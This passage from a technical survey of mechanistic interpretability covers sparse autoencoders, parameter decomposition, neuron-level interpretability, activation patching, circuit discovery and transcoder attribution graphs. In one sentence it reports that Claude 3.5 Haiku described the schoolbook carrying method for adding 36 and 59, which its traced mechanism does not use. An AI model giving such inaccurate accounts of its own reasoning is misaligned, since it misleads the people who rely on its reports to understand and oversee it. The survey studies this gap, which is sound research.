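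Later work suggests that this instability is less damaging than it sounds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The others matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. In a synthetic test where the true features occupied several dimensions, different autoencoders learned the same space but represented it with different axes. Another problem is that autoencoders can produce plausible features even for networks with random, untrained weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out.

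### Splitting the weights instead

A network's weights carry out its computation, and its activations are the results. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes splitting the weights themselves into *parameter components*. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that these components add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any given input, and that each be as simple as possible.

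Storing each component as a full set of weights would take as much memory as the network itself. The stochastic method therefore splits each weight matrix W into simpler pieces, each defined by two directions, u and v:

W·x = u1·(v1·x) + u2·(v2·x) + u3·(v3·x) + …

Each piece multiplies the direction u by the input's component along the direction v, so its output is zero when the input has no such component. A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle overlapping features.

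Deciding which pieces an input needs is harder. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, the first method ranked pieces by their estimated influence and kept a fixed number. The stochastic method trains a second network to estimate each piece's importance to the input, from 0 to 1. During training, a piece with importance 1 stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. The output should stay the same under every allowed combination of shrinkages.

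The phrase "whatever combination" is important because removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces together is a weaker test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass as unimportant, even though removing either one alone changes the output. The weaker test would also accept a fake decomposition with a separate, made-up piece for each training example. Each piece would give the right answer on its own example but reveal nothing about the network. This decomposition fails if the other examples' pieces can be left partly on, because they spoil the answer.

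Because nobody can test every combination, the stochastic method tries random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, added an optimizer that searches for the most damaging combinations. They applied this version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use after training, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. Allowing eight times as many pieces barely changed the number in use, which stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently). In transcoders, which are trained to replace MLP layers and use dictionaries much like an autoencoder's, the number of entries in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

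The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when its loss matched that of the pieces.

| Pieces used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
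| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last two rows show the short descriptions, which use about 200 pieces per token. They recover roughly as much compute as the GPT-4 autoencoder did, but they cover every layer's attention and MLP matrices at once, in a far smaller model. The optimizer can still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions match and grows as they move apart. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an optimizer can exploit random noise in unused parts of a network, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

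One advantage of the method is that it works on attention layers, which have no neurons. In the layer that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* studies most closely, every query and key piece was spread over several attention heads, so someone reading one head at a time would have seen only fragments. The pieces can also be edited by hand. One piece responds to the first character of an emoticon, and changing what it writes made the model tend to finish emoticons with a surprised "o". Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the paper acknowledges that the example was cherry-picked. A commenter in the paper's online discussion raised another limit, which is that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in a layer if all of them were active on every token.

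### The case for going back to neurons

Meanwhile, the case against neurons was weakening. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. In October 2026 Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, went further and argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence for superposition.

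Part of Cammarata's argument for reading neurons rests on InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons seemed readable. Cammarata added ordinary architectural improvements, kept the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of network sizes, Cammarata also found that smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would lead us to expect. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, certain combinations of neurons gave better explanations than single neurons. Both results could be right, because Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret layers partly to its architecture.

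For language models the evidence is more tentative. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two *poles*. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata argues that an apparent mixture is often a single meaning that grew in steps. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final texts might count two jobs where someone who had watched the neuron develop would count one. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how far one looks into weak activations.

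*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The neurons removed differ from token to token, so this doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable.

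A 2.9% rise isn't obviously small, either. In Bushnaq and colleagues' table, a 4.8% rise, from 2.71 to 2.84, was equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the training compute. That conversion won't hold for a model about 500 times larger, but it is a reason not to judge the damage by the percentage alone.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the count also omits the neurons in a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with 7.8% when only the chosen experts are counted. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%. This is still sparse, so the correction weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

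The absolute number of neurons needed per token is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to read a whole computation. inneratom-ai tested 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of non-expert models. In expert models, the router may make neurons look more selective than they are by sending them similar tokens. inneratom-ai found signs of this in two other models but hasn't yet checked the one that Tigges and colleagues used.

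### Can a description replace a neuron?

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of what makes each neuron fire. A judge model that saw only the description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because the description can be too broad and still pass. If a neuron responded only to the word "Colorado", the description "American states" would separate its passages from random ones almost as well as the correct description. Passages about Utah would be a harder test, since they fit the description but wouldn't make the neuron fire.

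The simulation test is more demanding. It removes a neuron, then fills in activations that a model has guessed, token by token, from the neuron's description. The guesses undid 73% of the damage to predictions that could be undone. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be undone, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.058, or 58% of the total damage. The figure also applies only where the neuron fires strongly, and it doesn't measure how errors would build up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

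Strong activations seem to matter most. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range, and that most neurons have only one important role there, though they accept that some are polysemantic. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B. Judged by their strongest activations, neurons were about as coherent as transcoder features, but they scored noticeably worse over the full range. Neurons were also poor at detecting very specific concepts. In a search for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on its phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron almost never did. In late layers, however, more than half of all transcoder feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron.

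Another gap is the choice of text used to test explanations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation shows its value in unfamiliar situations, and calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Reading the prompt helps least in predicting what the model will do in these cases.

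Some of the disagreement comes from asking what makes a neuron fire instead of what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, and only the sign and size change with the input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" both times, although the inputs look unrelated. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

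Even if MLP neurons are readable, other parts of a transformer may still have superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but thinks that having it in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. One piece of evidence against superposition in the neurons is that VPD found fewer MLP pieces than there are MLP neurons. If this view is right, researchers could read the MLPs neuron by neuron but would still need learned directions or pieces of the weights for the residual stream and the attention layers.

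A single neuron can also be too small a unit. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of up to 128 neurons that repeatedly work together. On 10.3% of new prompts, they found a group that accounted for what at least one layer's MLP contributed to the prediction, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They looked only at the last token of each prompt, and they note that failing to find a group doesn't mean none exists.

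One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six, plus four neurons that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, left the predictions nearly intact, with a median divergence of 0.053, although the six layers contain 86,016 neurons. In that stripped-down model, removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the others made up for it, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

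## Finding which parts produce a behaviour

Once researchers have chosen their units, they need to find out which ones a given behaviour depends on. They usually do this by changing a unit's value partway through a run, letting the rest of the network compute the output from there, and measuring how much it changes. The earlier experiment on the XOR network did this by giving h2 the value it takes on another input. In a transformer, the aim is to find a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts and connections that can carry out the behaviour more or less on its own.

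### Removing and swapping values

*Ablation* removes an internal value, and *activation patching* overwrites it with the value from a different input. Suppose a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". To find out whether a particular attention head contributes, a researcher can:

1. Run the model on this sentence, the clean input, and record its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
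2. Run it on an altered input, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the head's output.
3. Run the clean input again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one.
4. Record the difference between the two scores again.

If the difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the head carried information about the names that the prediction relies on. If the difference barely changes, the head may be irrelevant, or other parts may have compensated, as happened with the six vowel neurons.

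*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes alternatives to taking the replacement value from another sentence. The simplest is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts may rely on a head's usual output much as they rely on a bias. Many researchers therefore use the head's average output over a set of similar sentences. This removes whatever varies between the sentences, such as the names, and keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that a name should come next. Researchers can also overwrite a single connection, so that only one later part receives the altered value.

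To test a whole circuit, researchers overwrite everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. This is the circuit's *faithfulness*:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the chosen measure, such as the difference between the two names' scores, and m(nothing) is its value with every part overwritten. If the circuit alone gives 3.5, nothing gives 0.4 and the full model gives 4.0, then

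faithfulness = (3.5 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 3.1 / 3.6 ≈ 0.86

Faithfulness is not the same as fidelity, so a faithfulness of 0.86 doesn't mean that the circuit and the model give the same answer 86% of the time. The score is above 1 if the circuit outperforms the full model, and below 0 if it does worse than an empty circuit (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*).

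### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced the most studied circuit in any language model. The circuit finds the indirect object ("Mary") in sentences like this one. It is part of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56 logits, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

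A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. They fall into seven groups:

| Heads | Where they work | Where they attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
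| Duplicate token | the second "John" | the first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | the same position, found by another route |
| S-inhibition | the final "to" | the second "John" | a signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
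| Backup name mover | the final "to" | varies | the name, if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Their method, *path patching*, overwrites a head's output only along chosen routes, which separates its direct effect on a destination from its effects through other heads. They first found three name movers, which give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching those four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Finally, they traced back from the S-inhibition heads to the duplicate token and induction heads.

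These last two groups mostly pass on a location. When Wang and colleagues patched in these groups' outputs from sentences with altered position information, the score difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect.

When Wang and colleagues set every head outside the circuit to its average, the score difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. (They divided the two figures without subtracting a baseline.) They left all the MLPs in place and didn't explain what the MLPs do, although removing all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model unable to perform the task.

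A faithful circuit can also omit relevant components. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one. A circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful, but removing that copy from both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail while the model still works. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the model to have similar scores when any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both.

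Removing all three name movers lowered the score difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favours networks with backups. They added the eight strongest backup heads to the circuit. Its score difference then stayed close to the model's when they removed random sets of heads, or a whole group, from both. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left the two score differences 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the model's original score difference of 3.56.

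A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did. It would have looked better on faithfulness alone, but removing parts at random was enough to show that it was incomplete.

The account led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should cause more errors. Inserting an extra sentence about Mary made the model rank "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an extra sentence about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

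### Automating the search

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output, too many to trace by hand for each new behaviour. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards, overwriting one connection at a time. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. This takes thousands of model runs.

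A cheaper method, edge attribution patching, estimates what each of those runs would have shown:

estimated effect = (altered value − clean value) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the measure changes with the value. A single backward pass through the network gives the slope for every connection. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) explain in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score the whole model.

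The estimate can be badly wrong if the slope changes between the two inputs. Suppose the measure is ReLU(a − 1), and a is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the altered one. Overwriting 3 with 0 lowers the measure from 2 to 0, an effect of −2. The slope at the clean value is 1, which gives an estimate of −3, while the slope at the altered value is 0, which gives an estimate of 0. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. Here the slope is 1 for two-thirds of the way and 0 for the rest, so with enough points the estimate is −3 × 2/3 = −2, the correct effect.

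In GPT-2 small, a connection's importance varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effects and found that the standard deviation was often around half the mean. With the simple gradient estimate, it was often larger than the mean.

All of these methods start afresh for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead trains a single agent to prune GPT-2 small for many behaviours, using reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error from rewards. EAP-IG first narrows the 32,000 connections to 3,000. At each step, the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, remove all connections out of one part of the model, or stop. Its reward grows as the circuit shrinks but drops sharply if faithfulness falls below a target. Faithfulness here measures how closely the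 circuit's complete next-token predictions match those of the full model, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score of a model with every connection cut.

The agent trained on twelve behaviours, which were variants of the indirect-object task, predicting a later year, and completing a function's documentation. Khadka then froze it and applied it to seven new ones. It kept 628 connections for choosing "he" or "she", with a faithfulness of 0.997, and 1,175 for a simple syllogism, with a faithfulness of only 0.826. Earlier studies had identified 44 important parts across six of the seven behaviours, and the agent's circuits contained 42 of them. A circuit with hundreds of connections can involve a large share of the model's 156 heads and MLPs, however, which weakens this evidence.

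A short period of extra training on the new behaviour cut the syllogism circuit to 290 connections, with a faithfulness of 0.92. Agents trained from scratch for more than twice as long ended with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large, so the first agent had evidently learned something about pruning in general.

However, it is not yet a better way to find circuits. The table shows the number of connections each method kept when aiming for a faithfulness of at least 0.9, with the number of model runs in brackets. EAP-IG needs very few runs.

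| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Later year | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| "He" or "she" | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | target missed with 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. The agent's figures for the last two rows also leave out the extra training, which took about 40,000 runs per behaviour. The original training took about 600,000 runs. None of the three methods is guaranteed to find the smallest possible circuit, which is intractable to find in general.

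### How the test changes the answer

Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit while varying the details of the experiment. The original score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with their averages, only at positions where the circuit doesn't use those heads. Replacing individual connections instead raised the median score well above 100%. The score fell when the replacement values came from another sentence, or when values were replaced at every position. The circuit also scored higher on sentences where the repeated name came first.

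Faithfulness even depends on whether the score differences are averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 0.6. Averaging first gives a faithfulness of 100%, because both pairs add up to 4.1. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 87.5% and 600%, which average to 344%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first gave substantially higher figures, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent.

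Wu and colleagues show that such extreme scores usually come from prompts on which the full model hardly prefers either answer, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. These scores don't mean that the circuit is missing something important. There is more reason to doubt the averages, since the example averages 100% despite an error of 0.5 on each prompt.

Some of the disagreement between removal methods is legitimate because they test different things. Miller and colleagues describe a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are *x*. One of its connections matters only because it carries each character's position. Setting that connection to zero removes this information and breaks the model, but patching in its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. The connection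 is therefore part of the circuit under the first method only. Similarly, researchers should use zeros if they want the indirect-object circuit to include the decision to output a name, and averages if they take that decision for granted.

Other differences between circuits are harder to excuse because they arise from a choice between reasonable settings. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for the task of predicting a later year, with two reasonable groups of settings. One produced a circuit of 28 connections and the other a circuit of 10. The circuits matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of prompts, but they shared only three of the 35 connections that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 0.086. Redrawing the example prompts from the same collection was enough to reduce the average overlap between circuits to 0.56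 across the models and tasks tested. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can guarantee that a circuit will survive a few changes to its examples.

A circuit may also not be very specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits of heads and whole MLPs for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, mostly because they contained the same MLPs. Circuits found for the same task by two scoring methods had an overlap of only 0.23.

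Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of any one prompt's circuit.

### One task, several circuits

Most searches average scores over many prompts and return one circuit, which assumes that the model handles all prompts in the same way. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when this is false. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a single circuit using a mix of two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate ones combined, with only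 2% of its connections in neither, so high faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

A circuit found on one version of a task can also fail on another version. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group.

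Wu and colleagues found an even sharper split in GPT-2 small when the task was to choose a singular or plural verb. The prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues found a much milder effect, with an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing. However, they didn't paraphrase the verb prompts, and they compared circuits averaged over many prompts, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts.

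In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) extracted a circuit for each prompt in the indirect-object task. The circuits formed distinct clusters that use different mechanisms to identify the right name, so the task's 26-head circuit may be a composite of several circuits.

Differences like these can show up in behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, had Gemma-2-2b add pairs of numbers with one to eight digits each and compared its circuits for all 64 combinations of lengths. The circuits formed about five families, depending on whether the first number was longer, the second was longer, and so on. That count depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same, and a loose enough threshold leaves only one family. But the model's accuracy also differed, sometimes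 by more than 20 percentage points between putting the longer number first and putting it second, although the order doesn't change the sum.

It also matters to anyone who wants to use a circuit to control a model. Wu and colleagues report one circuit that pushed the model towards plural verbs on one prompt but towards singular verbs when they patched it in on another.

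## Swapping layers for readable substitutes

Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit leaves GPT-2 small's MLPs in place without explaining them. When layers are hard to read, researchers can train a more readable substitute for each, put the substitutes into the network, and trace circuits through them. They can also train a new network whose circuits are small from the start.

### Transcoders

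A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it receives, so it doesn't show how a layer turned its input into its output. A *transcoder* has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it receives an MLP's input, x, and learns to predict the MLP's output. If f is the list of feature strengths and ŷ is the prediction, then

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + a penalty on the strengths in f

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe a transcoder as a wider, sparsely active imitation of an MLP layer. They trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

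The main benefit of transcoders is simpler connections between features. A signal from one autoencoder feature to another in a later layer may pass through thousands of non-linear neurons, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. Transcoder features replace those neurons. If one feature writes (2, 1) to the residual stream and a later feature reads along (1, −0.5), their direct connection is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5 for every input, ignoring the rescaling steps.

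But a substitute can reproduce a layer's outputs by different steps. The two-neuron XOR network is a tiny MLP, and the following features match it on all four binary inputs:

f1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = f1 + f2

A sparsity penalty would favour the substitute, because at most one of its features is active at a time, whereas the input (1, 1) activates both of the original neurons. But the substitute's features mean "the first input without the second" and "the second input without the first", which the original network doesn't compute. For the input (3, 0), the substitute gives 3, while the original gives −1.

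Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output for layer 3, for example, is

ŷ3 = D(1→3)·f1 + D(2→3)·f2 + D(3→3)·f3

where f1, f2 and f3 are now the lists of feature strengths at the first three layers, and each D is a separate decoder. This shortens the circuits. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders, trained one per layer, produced a chain of seven steps in which every feature represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer.

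### The replacement model

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues' best version for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the rate on ordinary text could well be higher. For Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features. Its predictions of the MLP outputs had a normalized error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

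Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on the paper's test prompts. That figure and the 50% come from different models and different kinds of text, so they don't show that replacement models have improved.

Because errors in one layer feed into the next, Ameisen and colleagues don't study the replacement model directly. For each prompt they build a *local replacement model*:

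1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its rescaling factors and the output of every MLP.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, but keep the recorded attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed.
3. At each layer and position, add an *error term*, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

If an MLP's output along some direction is 5.0 and the features predict 4.2, the local model adds an error term of 0.8. It therefore matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt, even if the features are poor. The match is no longer guaranteed if a researcher turns off a feature, because later features respond but the error term stays at 0.8, even if the real MLP would have behaved differently.

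With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*, with arrows running from the prompt's tokens to the predicted token. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. They usually cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, and then group similar features by hand.

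### Adding 36 and 59

One of their graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. To label the features, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. The graph has two main routes, which run side by side:

- **Last digit.** Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". This activates "the sum ends in 5".
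- **Rough size.** Features for the approximate size of each number activate one for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates "the sum is near 92".

The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Features that combine the two routes raise the score of that answer.

The middle step in each route is a kind of lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for having one. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose we wanted a single feature to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Writing T(a, b) for its total minus the threshold,

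T(1, 4) + T(2, 3) = T(1, 3) + T(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. At least one intermediate step is therefore necessary.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their usual values. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the rest of the last-digit route but left the rough-size route mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as though the model had counted the remaining 9 twice. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas counting the 6 twice would have given 92. The experiment is good evidence that the model handles the last digit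 separately, but weaker evidence about exactly how the digits combine.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the same lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the next token was the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This result is more convincing than the first experiment because it confirms the feature's role in a context that looks nothing like "36+59=".

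When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but that procedure does not appear in the graph.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are drawn from these successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

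Some of the rest is in the error terms, which have no explanation. Ameisen and colleagues measure the error terms' share with a *replacement score*, the fraction of the influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the prompt's tokens. If the output depends entirely on one feature, and that feature gets 60% of its input from tokens and 40% from an error term, the score is 0.6. A second measure, *completeness*, is less strict because it also counts the fully explained link between the feature and the output. In one example graph, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness of 0.80. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt.

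Newer versions are at least as complete by these measures. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, reports scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training a transcoder for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports averages of 0.617 and 0.902 over 100 prompts, the best of the four designs it compares. Scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other because they depend on the model, the prompts and the number of active features.

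In bad cases, error terms hide nearly all of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and they couldn't trace why the model refused. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like this. This weakness makes the method less useful for studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

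Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because it follows an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the answer "B" came from the option labelled B, but not how the model identified that option as correct.

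The interventions are also limited as tests, because researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

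### Trying it on a known mechanism

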